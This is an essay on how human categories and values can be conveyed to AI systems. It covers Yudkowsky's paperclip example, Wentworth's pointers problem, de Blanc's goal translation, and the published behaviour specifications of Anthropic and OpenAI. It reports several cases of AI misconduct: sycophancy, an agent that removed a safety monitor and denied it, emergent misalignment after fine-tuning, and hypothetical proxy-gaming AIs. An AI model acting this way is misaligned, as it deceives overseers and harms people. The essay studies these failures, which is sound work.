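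People can also have honest reasons to accept worse predictions. A boundary that everyone can find, such as the age of legal adulthood, lets people coordinate. Another commenter imagined a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. If people were equally happy with the hallucination and a real fire, they might reasonably use "fireplace" for both when talking to an architect. Davis agreed that this could be a good category for people who care only about the experience, but he objected to widening the word merely because the manufacturer would otherwise be sad. The commenter answered that people might knowingly want to please the manufacturer, in which case the wider word would deceive nobody about their reasons.

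The title of Davis's essay is therefore too sweeping. Deception is one good explanation for a boundary that makes predictions worse, but coordination and courtesy are others. Davis allows for some of this when he discusses meat. Campaigners against factory farming have a moral reason to count even poor substitutes as meat, while farmers have a financial reason to exclude even excellent ones. Davis accepts that the calculations don't determine whether taste or texture should matter more, and that a generous definition might be right if it prevented enough suffering. He insists only that the definition would still make predictions worse. Alexander could agree, and much of their remaining dispute is about whether to call such a choice a mistake.

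### Keep, restate or discard

Davis also suggests a way to find out what purpose an awkward boundary serves. We can learn what someone is aiming at by changing the circumstances and seeing what they do. For example, if a machine pays to turn off a switch during a gambling game, it might be gambling badly or it might just prefer the switch off, and ending the game would help to show which. A designer can test a category the same way, by asking what change would make people draw the boundary somewhere else.

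| What would move the boundary | Example | Likely cause | What to do with the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want something different | The gardener acquires a taste for dandelions | Values | Restate it, naming whose wishes it depends on |
| An authority changes the rule | Congress rewrites the tariff | Convention | Keep it, and give the rule and its date |
| People have more memory or more words | Casual speakers learn to tell beetles from woodlice | Limited capacity | Keep it for conversation, and use finer categories for prediction |
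| People learn a fact they had wrong | Chemists discover what happens when things burn | Error | Discard it, but record what it was meant to explain |
| The speaker no longer gains from a listener's mistake | The factory pays by weight of metal | Deception | Discard it, and return to the boundary that predicts better |

Designers can rarely run these tests as experiments, but they can sometimes compare different periods or places instead. If a boundary moved on the day a law took effect, or differs between two countries whose people want much the same things, convention is the likely cause. Values and deception are harder to separate, because someone who profits from a boundary can claim to prefer it for its own sake. Asking whether they would still want it if every listener remembered exactly what it included can help. An AI system that discards a misleading category still has to keep track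 of how people use the word, or it will misinterpret job titles such as "vice president".

When a category has more than one cause, as "lethal" does, the designer has to treat each part separately. US law generally counts people as dead only if their heart and breathing have permanently stopped or their entire brain, including the brainstem, has permanently stopped working. The victim of Yudkowsky's second poison still breathes without a machine, so is legally alive. A machine that has to predict what a hospital will do should keep the legal category. If a machine has to protect people from what they fear, the designer should instead define death for it as the permanent loss of the mind, and tell it that people disagree about how much damage that takes.

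## Conveying a category by definition, examples and written principles

A designer can teach a machine the boundary of a human category by labeling examples, giving a definition, or writing down principles and relying on the machine's judgment. Examples work only if the machine is already biased toward the right sort of grouping. A definition works only if the designer and the machine interpret its words the same way, and principles work only if the machine would settle new cases much as the designer would.

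### What ten examples leave open

Suppose a household robot has to learn what its owner counts as trash, and it notices only whether an object is broken, made of paper, dirty or on the floor. These four yes-or-no features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of object. The owner could keep or discard each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories of trash. Each kind she labels rules out half of the remaining categories, so ten labels leave 2⁶ = 64. For any kind she hasn't labeled, 32 of these categories include it and 32 don't, so the labels alone give the robot no information about whether it is trash.

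The robot can do much better if it favors simple rules. These stand in here for the natural categories that a real learner would already have noticed. Suppose the robot considers only the 3⁴ = 81 rules that require, forbid or ignore each of the four features, and the owner discards anything broken. If she labels any five broken kinds and any five unbroken ones, "broken" is the only rule of the 81 that fits all her labels, so the robot sorts the other six kinds correctly.

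Now suppose she makes an exception for broken things that are clean, not paper and not on the floor, because one of them is her grandmother's cracked vase.

| What the owner means by "trash" | Did she label the vase's kind? | Simple rules that fit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything broken | It makes no difference | 1 | The robot sorts everything correctly |
| Anything broken, except the vase's kind | No | 1 | The robot throws away the vase |
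| Anything broken, except the vase's kind | Yes | Usually 0 | The robot can tell that its rules are too simple |

If she never labels the vase's kind, the robot receives the same ten labels whether or not she makes the exception. Because it prefers simple rules, it will assume she doesn't, and it will be confidently wrong if she does. More examples of the ten kinds it already knows won't help.

The robot can't avoid this by having no preferences. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) cite the no-free-lunch theorem in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. It shows that without prior knowledge, all learners generalize equally well on average across every possible world. The main mathematical theories of learning offer guarantees for new cases that resemble the training data, but there is no general guarantee for cases that differ from it. Models have become far more capable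 since 2024, but this does not provide such a guarantee.

Examples can also leave out the context that determined their labels. Ilievski and colleagues mention work by the linguist William Labov, who found that people may call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase depending on whether they imagine it holding soup or flowers. A labeled photograph of the empty vessel would not show what the labeler had imagined in it.

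Still, examples have one great advantage for an unnatural category, which is that the owner can decide whether to keep each broken thing when she sees it, even if she can't explain why she keeps some of them.

### Paperclips and happiness

"Paperclip" is a fairly natural category for most people, because they can check whether a thing holds papers together. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a trainer who cares about paperclips for their own sake, so this check can't be used to determine what counts as one. The trainer shows an AI many paperclips and many other objects, including near misses such as staples and glue sticks. The AI then agrees with the trainer about which objects in a further set are paperclips, and the trainer gives it the goal of producing paperclips.

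The AI later becomes powerful enough to kill everyone and remake the world. It now considers a boundary case the trainer never thought of, paperclips the size of molecules. The trainer would have agonized over these and decided they were not real paperclips, but none of the examples showed that size mattered, so the AI fills the universe with them. The trainer's tests could not have revealed the problem, since they also contained only things the trainer had thought of.

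The story depends on the AI using the category as a goal. A category used only to sort existing objects can be vague about kinds of objects that don't exist, but an AI that decides what to make can produce those objects, and has a reason to if they take fewer resources to produce.

Yudkowsky applied the argument to happiness in another essay that year, "Magical Categories". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Magical Categories*, a later discussion, the essay's main point is that people underestimate how complex their own unnatural categories are.

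One reader in that discussion asked why an AI would be clever enough to drug the whole population but not to see that drugged happiness isn't the real thing. Another answered that people already disagree about which pleasures count, so more intelligence wouldn't necessarily produce the distinction. The second reader also pointed out that the problem arises with uncontested words too. An AI that learns from examples of cats and rocks might separate warm things from cool ones, and then misclassify a dead cat or a warm hearthstone. People could add dead cats to the examples, but they don't think about heat when they tell cats from rocks, so they probably wouldn't see the need in advance.

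A modern image classifier would not confuse a cat with a hearthstone, because it has seen cats in many conditions. The difficulty remains for features that rarely vary in the training data.

### Where a definition has to end

The trainer might try to avoid the problem by defining a paperclip as anything to which the trainer says "yes" when the AI asks. Yudkowsky replied that "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" are further categories that the AI has to learn. The trainer would not want a question to count as asking if the AI had threatened them first, or an altered copy of the trainer to count as "me" if the AI had built it to agree to everything.

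Every definition passes the work on to other words in this way, so it matters where the chain stops.

| Word | A possible definition | What one must understand next | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal adult | A person at least 18 years old | Birth, year | A birth certificate and a calendar |
| Weed | A plant growing where the gardener doesn't want it | Plant, wanting | A natural category and one person's wishes |
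| Harm | Making someone worse off | What is good for a person | No test that everyone accepts |

The chain of definitions for "legal adult" ends in a document and a count of years, which a person and a machine can both check, and this is why a short definition works so well for many conventions. The chain for "weed" ends partly in "plant", which the machine has probably learned already, and partly in the gardener's wishes, which the machine can infer from what she pulls up. "Harm" is the hardest because its definition may be circular. Someone might explain "worse off" in terms of a person's interests, then explain those interests in terms of what harms that person. Some human terms may correspond to nothing in the world, in which case the chain would have no end.

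A loose definition can be enough to convey a natural category, since the listener only has to find the right cluster, but an unnatural category needs an exact definition. Changing "at least 18" to "over 18", for example, excludes everyone who is 18.

### Human usage as part of the world

These arguments mostly concern machines that learn categories from the objects themselves. Today's language models learn largely from what people have written, so how people use category words is part of what the models are trained to predict. A model can better continue a gardening column after having learned which plants gardeners consider weeds, and an American judgment about import duties after having learned that a court once ruled that tomatoes are vegetables.

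The best answer to the problem facing Yudkowsky's trainer is that a model that has read about paperclips has already learned the groupings people talk about. It doesn't have to choose among all the groupings that fit a set of examples, and one word may be enough to pick out the right one. When it considers a molecular paperclip, it can draw on what people have written about toys, copies and fakes, and predict that the trainer would object.

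The AI company Anthropic relies on this reasoning in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they "expect Claude’s reasoning to draw on human concepts by default", given how much human text Claude learns from.

In the color-naming experiments, the best models matched English speakers closely, but many others did not. Models have also been less accurate at judging fine differences in typicality, and boundary cases depend on those differences.

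If people have at least ten versions of each common noun's meaning, a model that learns "harm" from everyone's writing still has to work out which version a particular speaker means. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that a capable model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, where answers can be checked objectively, but that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" about values. A model could learn from human text exactly what each side in a dispute would call harmful and still need someone to tell it which view to act on.

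Researchers use the term concept alignment for getting people and machines to sort things into matching categories. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and machines can work together if the machine's output matches human concepts, even if the machine produced it by a different process. This is a lower standard than having the same thoughts, but the output must still match in the cases that matter to the team. They also report that in many fields, teams of people and AI perform worse than the better of the two would alone. Mismatched concepts are only one possible reason.

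A machine whose categories differ from people's can misjudge what they value as well as what they mean. Suppose a machine sees a customer pay the same for jadeite as for nephrite. If it assumes she distinguishes the two minerals, it will conclude that she likes them equally. But she may think all jade is one mineral, and might pay more for jadeite if she knew the difference. The machine has to work out her categories before it can infer her preferences from what she buys.

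### When a model knows a category but doesn't follow it

A model can understand a category without using it to guide its behavior. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' published rules, notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's guidelines. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback signals.

GPT-4o had probably learned what flattery is, since people have written about it for thousands of years. Its flattery more likely came from training on judgments of its answers, which are ambiguous in the same way as other examples. Answers that people rate highly may fit both "helpful" and "pleasing", so rewarding only the rating doesn't ensure that training will make the model helpful, as its developers intended, rather than pleasing.

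Askell and Carlsmith describe a similar risk with rules. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this didn't help them, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person. Their current understanding is that training even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. This is one of their reasons for explaining rules, since an explanation can rule out some of the categories that would fit the behavior alone.

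So the argument from human text weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a machine would fail to form the right category, but it does much less to answer the worry that training will attach the machine's goals to a different category.

### "Harm" and "honesty" in two published documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to follow written principles. Anthropic addresses its constitution mainly to Claude. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, was mainly for people, so they could debate and criticize it. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. Its models should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open about what they do, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to "exercise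 good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address".

Formal definitions play a small part. The definitions section of an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covered "assistant", "token" and "user" but not "harm" or "honesty". Anthropic, however, uses "broadly safe" to mean that Claude does not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, which is much narrower than the usual meaning of "safe".

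**Harm.** OpenAI lists the worst harms. The 2025 edition ruled out helping with nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance, among other things, and the October 2026 edition keeps these red lines. A list leaves less room for argument than the word "harm" alone, but its items still need interpretation. Deciding whether a policy amounts to persecution requires a moral judgment, whereas a physicist could say what makes something a nuclear weapon.

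Below that level, OpenAI uses example cases. In one it published in March 2026, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI considers it a violation to insist that the user first justify the business ethically. Someone who knew only that tobacco kills people might have put the boundary elsewhere.

For other harms, the new edition relies on consequences and ordinary expectations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the model also needs explicit permission for side effects that would be worse for other people than social norms allow. The definitions therefore ultimately depend on social norms, which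 a model can learn from text, although they differ between places.

Anthropic leaves more to judgment from the start. It asks Claude to avoid actions that are "inappropriately dangerous or harmful", and the word "inappropriately" leaves Claude to decide how much harm is acceptable in a given case. It sets only a few absolute prohibitions, such as giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Askell and Carlsmith think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could otherwise manipulate the model. They concede that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate.

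OpenAI wrote in March that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", because it can conflict with other values. The Spec then also asked the model to be warm, and OpenAI settled the conflict by allowing politeness but not white lies that might amount to flattery. In the new edition of the Spec, honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, so the model must not, for example, make unsupported claims about what it has stored in or deleted from its memory.

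Anthropic presents honesty as part of an ethical tradition Claude already knows. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* reports Anthropic's view that honesty matters partly because it is "a core aspect of human ethics". But ordinary usage doesn't settle every case, since many good people tell white lies. Statements made while playing a character or devil's advocate, which nobody takes as the speaker's own view, are what the constitution calls "performative assertions".

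OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution are closer than a contrast between rules and judgment suggests. The new Spec warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may predict what a person would conclude after more thought, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the person has already made. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), however, thinks in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec still consists of rules for action, while the constitution emphasizes character, and that the gap may have widened.

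In one of the new examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts both ordering it right away and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The two violations show the limits of acceptable behavior on both sides, which is more informative than a single correct answer.

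Mowshowitz complains that many of the other new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Counting the possible categories supports this criticism, because an example narrows them down only if at least one that the reader still considers plausible would have given a different answer. OpenAI itself said in March that its examples usually involve hard cases near an important boundary.

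Both companies also prepare for a model that has learned the wrong category. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own ethical reasoning. The new Spec requires the model to remain corrigible, which means accepting correction and shutdown by people with the authority to order them. These rules could let a trainer stop an AI from making molecular paperclips, if the AI had understood "oversight" correctly.

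The evidence that written principles work is mixed. *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers against published specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its newer models followed the Spec better than older ones across a broad range of topics, though a small part of the improvement came from judging old models by new rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the October edition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Any plausible definition of honesty would rule out that denial, so a clearer definition would not have prevented it.

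## Conveying human values when their terms may match nothing

Wentworth uses the happiness of ghosts in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) to show why values are hard to convey even to a machine that is capable and willing to help. A man might light incense every evening to keep the ghosts of his ancestors content. He could add this wish to an AI system's written principles, but no definition of "ghost" would help the system find one. It also wouldn't be enough for the system to convince him that the ghosts were content, because he wants them to actually be content.

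### What values are about

Wentworth models a person as someone who has a world model and chooses the action a that maximizes:

E[u(X) | a]

X stands for all the variables in the person's world model. The utility function u assigns a number to each way those variables could turn out, and E is the average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. Real people are much less consistent than this, but the difficulty appears even in this idealized version. Because people mostly value things they can only infer, nearly everything u depends on is a latent variable. People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone whose brother disappeared ten years ago may hope he has had a happy life, even if they never find out.

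An AI that tries to help such a person meets three obstacles:

- A latent variable may have no counterpart in the world or in the AI's world model. Ghosts are one example, and perpetual motion machines are another.
- The person may never have estimated it. People work out only the parts of their world model that they need for a decision, yet they can value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about.
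- No data may settle it. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video, and a photograph of a smile doesn't show whether the smile is sincere.

The second obstacle also limits what an AI can learn by watching people choose. Suppose a mother values her daughter's happiness plus w times the happiness of a stranger in Peru. One school would give her daughter a happiness of 7 and another a happiness of 5, and the stranger's happiness is 6 either way. The schools score 7 + 6w and 5 + 6w. The difference is 2 whatever w is, so the AI can't learn from her choice how much she cares about the stranger. The same is true of any choice that doesn't affect the stranger.

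A person's latent variables feel to them like real things in the world. The pointers problem is to find which real thing, if any, each one corresponds to. Wentworth thinks this is often possible, since even an alien could notice the pattern people call "tree". If a latent variable is a natural latent, a machine that makes the same predictions is guaranteed to have something that determines it, but there is no such guarantee for a latent variable like "ghost".

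### Two shortcuts that fail

An AI could avoid the problem by maximizing the person's own estimate of how well things are going, but it might then raise the estimate without improving anything. Suppose a family judges from weekly photographs how happy their grandmother is in a care home. Better company would raise her happiness from 5 to 8 out of 10, and the family's estimate from 5 to 7. Coaching her to smile for the camera would leave her happiness at 5 but raise the estimate to 9, so an AI that maximizes the estimate would coach her.

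In Wentworth's own example, an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but the person notices it only when a picture happens to include a news report about mass graves. The AI may then learn that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of their results would remove the incentive to doctor the pictures. But the person would then have to predict each action's results, which takes more computation than anyone has and a more accurate world model than most people have. Some actions may not fit into the person's world model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

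The AI could instead adopt the person's world model, in which ghosts exist and can be happy. It would then know what the man with the incense wanted, but it would also share his mistakes. If he believed that angry ghosts cause fevers, the AI would treat his sick child with incense. Wentworth concludes that an AI will predict badly if it uses the person's model, but that the things the person values may not be defined if it doesn't.

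### Carrying a goal into a new world model

A machine that improves its own world model can run into the same difficulty. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal. Programmers could prevent this by defining the goal by sensor readings, which stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not the readings, and because the machine might manipulate whatever produces the readings.

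De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. The old world model has a fixed number of hidden states. For each action, it gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and for each state, the probability of each sensor reading. The new model has the same actions and sensors but different states. A translation φ turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states, and the machine uses these to work out what the new state is worth:

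U_new(s) = sum over old states o of φ(o given s) × U_old(o)

To find φ, the method also looks for a reverse translation from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose we translate a new state into old states, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the answer back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The method makes this comparison for every action in both directions, and also compares the sensor readings. It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and minimizes the total.

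De Blanc tried this on a machine in a corridor. It can step left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Its original model of the corridor has four cells, and the corrected model has five. In the best result from ten runs, the new end cells mapped to the old end cells, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle cell mapped about half to the old second cell and half to the old third.

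The first row of the table gives de Blanc's result, and the other two apply the same translation to different goals.

| Goal in the old corridor | New cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One point for each step from the left end | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The original goal survives because the machine can detect when it has reached the right end. The method's translation of the goal of standing in the third cell is arbitrary. In the old corridor, that cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. These are now different cells, and the translation favors the one near the right end. If someone wanted the third cell because of a lamp two steps from the left end, the translation would favor the wrong cell. The third goal also changes,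 because two of the four steps are now worth only half a point each.

A deeper difficulty arises when the old model's terms match nothing in the new one, as with ghosts. Suppose the old model has two states for an attic that look the same, one with a content ghost and one with a restless ghost. Waiting changes nothing, and lighting incense always makes the ghost content. The new model has only one state, an empty attic. Let p be the probability that the attic translates to "content ghost". The old model makes four predictions, one for each combination of ghost and action, and three of them end with a content ghost. The total mismatch is −3 ln p − ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 3/4.

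If a content ghost is worth 1 and a restless one 0, the attic is therefore worth 0.75 whatever the AI does, so the AI has no reason to light incense. If the old model had not included incense, the same calculation would give 0.5. The attic is the same in both cases, but its translated value depends on how many ways the man believed he could please a nonexistent ghost.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and offers it as a way to start the discussion. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. The search also produced different translations when started from different points. Most importantly, the translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so it ignores why anyone wanted a thing.

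### What the man would want instead

If the man learned that there are no ghosts, he might stop lighting incense. Or he might continue, either out of respect for his grandparents or because the ritual brings his family together each evening. His behavior so far is consistent with all three, so the AI could not have learned which to expect by watching him.

Learning that there are no ghosts would be a small matter for most people, since few of their other values depend on ghosts. They would still love their children, for example. The case is harder if the man also believes that he should be honest and care for his family because his ancestors would want it. He might then distrust his first reaction to the news and want time to think or someone to talk to. An AI that treated that first reaction as his true values would make a mistake he could have warned it about.

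One proposed remedy is for the AI to use whichever world model the person would accept as a better guide to the things they care about. A patient may trust a psychiatrist to judge the severity of their depression more accurately than they can, even if the psychiatrist sees it as several problems that reinforce one another rather than one hidden condition. The patient's category then corresponds to something in the psychiatrist's model, though something messier than the patient imagined. The remedy works less well for a man who cares about the happiness of ghosts, because he may have no idea what would count as a better guide to it.

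### Concepts about the thinker

Ghosts are an extreme case, and the size of the problem depends on how many of the things people value lack a counterpart in an AI's world model. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky came from this belief. If human concepts had no faithful translation into a powerful AI's world model, the AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it would have no way to represent what the words meant. It might care about keeping "humans" around, but replace people with something that took fewer resources and fitted its own version of the category. Wentworth thought it would be reasonable to conclude that doom was nearly certain in such a world, but he gave only about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky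 was right about the concepts.

Yudkowsky replied the next day with a more graded view. He thought an AI's concepts would probably resemble human ones where they serve to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. The match would be worse for concepts about possible actions, and worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings as well as on facts about the environment.

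Yudkowsky's example was "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand. An AI may have nothing like the human feeling of effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them, with no general notion of easiness. Yudkowsky added that a mapping might exist even here, because the idea is fairly general. But human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, both seemed heavily reflective to him.

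When a reader asked for examples, someone offered "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective concepts, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Another reader pointed out that many human values concern people's own experiences, such as happiness and pain, or their control over their own futures. If a robot only wanted less blue in the universe, its values would not be reflective, except to the extent that the robot itself was blue.

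Several readers objected that any reflective concept can be restated as a fact about the speaker. When a person calls a report easy to understand, they mean that it is easy for people like them. An AI that predicts what people do has a reason to learn this, much as a teacher who knows the right answer can better predict students' mistakes. One reader also noted that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not learn what electrons are from our physics books either. It would have to rediscover science on its own, and would find it hard to manipulate anyone. This is a good objection to the 2022 claim but a weak one to the graded version, which allows for a shared concept of electrons.

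About eighteen months after Yudkowsky's reply, Wentworth answered along similar lines. An AI would certainly not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does. But "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural abstraction for any mind that has to predict humans, though Wentworth was not confident of this. If so, designers could use the concept, provided they did not expect the AI to care about it just because the AI had the concept. Wentworth added that a powerful AI's first jobs should be mostly hard science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts.

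This answer seems right about what an AI could know, but the AI could still make a practical mistake. Suppose someone asks it for a plan that is easy to understand. It could apply either of two concepts, what is easy for people to understand or what is easy for itself. Many simple plans fit both, so examples of such plans would not show which concept it had used.

Wentworth also questioned whether corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky had explained it by asking an AI to imagine that it is prone to error and building another AI, and to consider how it would want that AI to behave. Wentworth agreed that this description is very reflective but argued that the behavior might not be. Someone who fetches nails for a carpenter should not wreck the workshop to get them, and should stop if the carpenter changes the plan. Sensible people pursue a goal this way when it matters only as part of someone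 else's project, and a mind could perhaps learn the pattern without examining itself. Wentworth suggested that corrigibility overlaps heavily with this way of pursuing goals, and might even be the same thing. If so, it would be easier to convey than human values, and a designer could reasonably start with it.

Yudkowsky also worried that even if an AI contains the right concept, current training methods may not reliably make the AI pursue it. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. But Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to do this reliably either, so they largely agree on this point.

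### Natural things to value and natural values

The things that people value can be natural abstractions even if human values are not. A machine could learn the category "forest" from either a logger or a hiker, but the category alone would not determine whether the forest should be cut down.

In an earlier discussion, Wentworth explained that a published estimate of about 70% was the probability that both the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions. Wentworth had since raised that estimate to at least 85%. Wentworth seemed less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures, and gave no number for that claim. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth put the chance that ordinary progress in AI would produce aligned systems without any special method at about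 10%. AI systems could therefore be likely to have the right concepts but unlikely to act on them.

Even if some concept of human values is natural, it may not be the one people want an AI to act on. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* argues that naturalness comes in degrees, and that the most natural concept of human values might be a minimal model of what many different accounts of them have in common. Its author thinks an AI could safely pursue this version. A reader objected that the AI would then learn something other than the values people want it to pursue, which sounds like the original problem. The objection seems fair, since what these accounts share might not cover the questions on which people differ.

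### A fault that spread

These arguments lead to different predictions about what a trained network contains, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model already trained to behave well. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for programming help answered with code that had security holes. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising dictators. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

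Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither had the same effect. The security course comparison is more informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject they made 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

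This bears on the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Wentworth because nobody told the models that insecure code, bad car advice and bank robbery belong together. People consider all three bad, and the models evidently had some grouping that connected them. If human ideas of good and bad were meaningless to a network, we would expect a fault in code to spread to other code, or to random topics in random ways.

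Wang and colleagues then looked for the grouping inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features, here about 2.1 million. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training and tested each one by strengthening or weakening it. One feature had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature.

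Nadaf found something similar in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same replies twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity showed how it represented the kind of person speaking. Blocking this part of the activity during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model, without this training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

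### Why the broad lesson wins

The training examples in these experiments fitted at least two lessons. A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money or to be bad in general. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability, and found the general one much easier for a model to reach. The household robot with the broken vase had the same weakness, since it settled on the simplest rule that fitted its examples.

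Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules for how fast it learned, to see whether a different training routine would lead it to the narrow lesson. No run learned the financial advice at least as well as another while behaving clearly better on other topics. A narrow solution may still exist, because they tested only one model and one subject, and changing the learning speed is a mild intervention. Nadaf's method did not isolate one either, because blocking the reckless persona also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on.

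The broad lesson was as easy to reverse as to teach. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

These results give some support to both sides of the exchange. A network can contain a broad, value-like grouping that a few examples can reach, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to point an AI at human values. But these models were trained on examples of one narrow fault, bad code, and took on a different character. Yudkowsky had this kind of failure in mind when he doubted that training can aim an AI at the intended concept.

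### A direction without a boundary

If a model's answers get better when someone turns a feature down and worse when they turn it up, that feature gives a direction from good to bad. It does not show where the model would draw the line between good and bad, or whether people would draw it in the same place.

The scoring in these experiments concentrates on clear cases. In Betley and colleagues' method, another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 and makes reasonable sense. An answer that suggests robbing a bank easily qualifies. Suppose a test has 950 clear cases and 50 boundary cases. A model that agrees with people on every clear case and half of the boundary cases will agree with them 97.5% of the time, even though it does no better than guessing on the boundary cases.

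Some evidence suggests the line is in a different place. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular but harmless tastes in music, architecture and other things. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the original evaluation questions. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, had a notably smaller effect. Few people would connect harmless tastes with wrongdoing, but the two were connected in the model.

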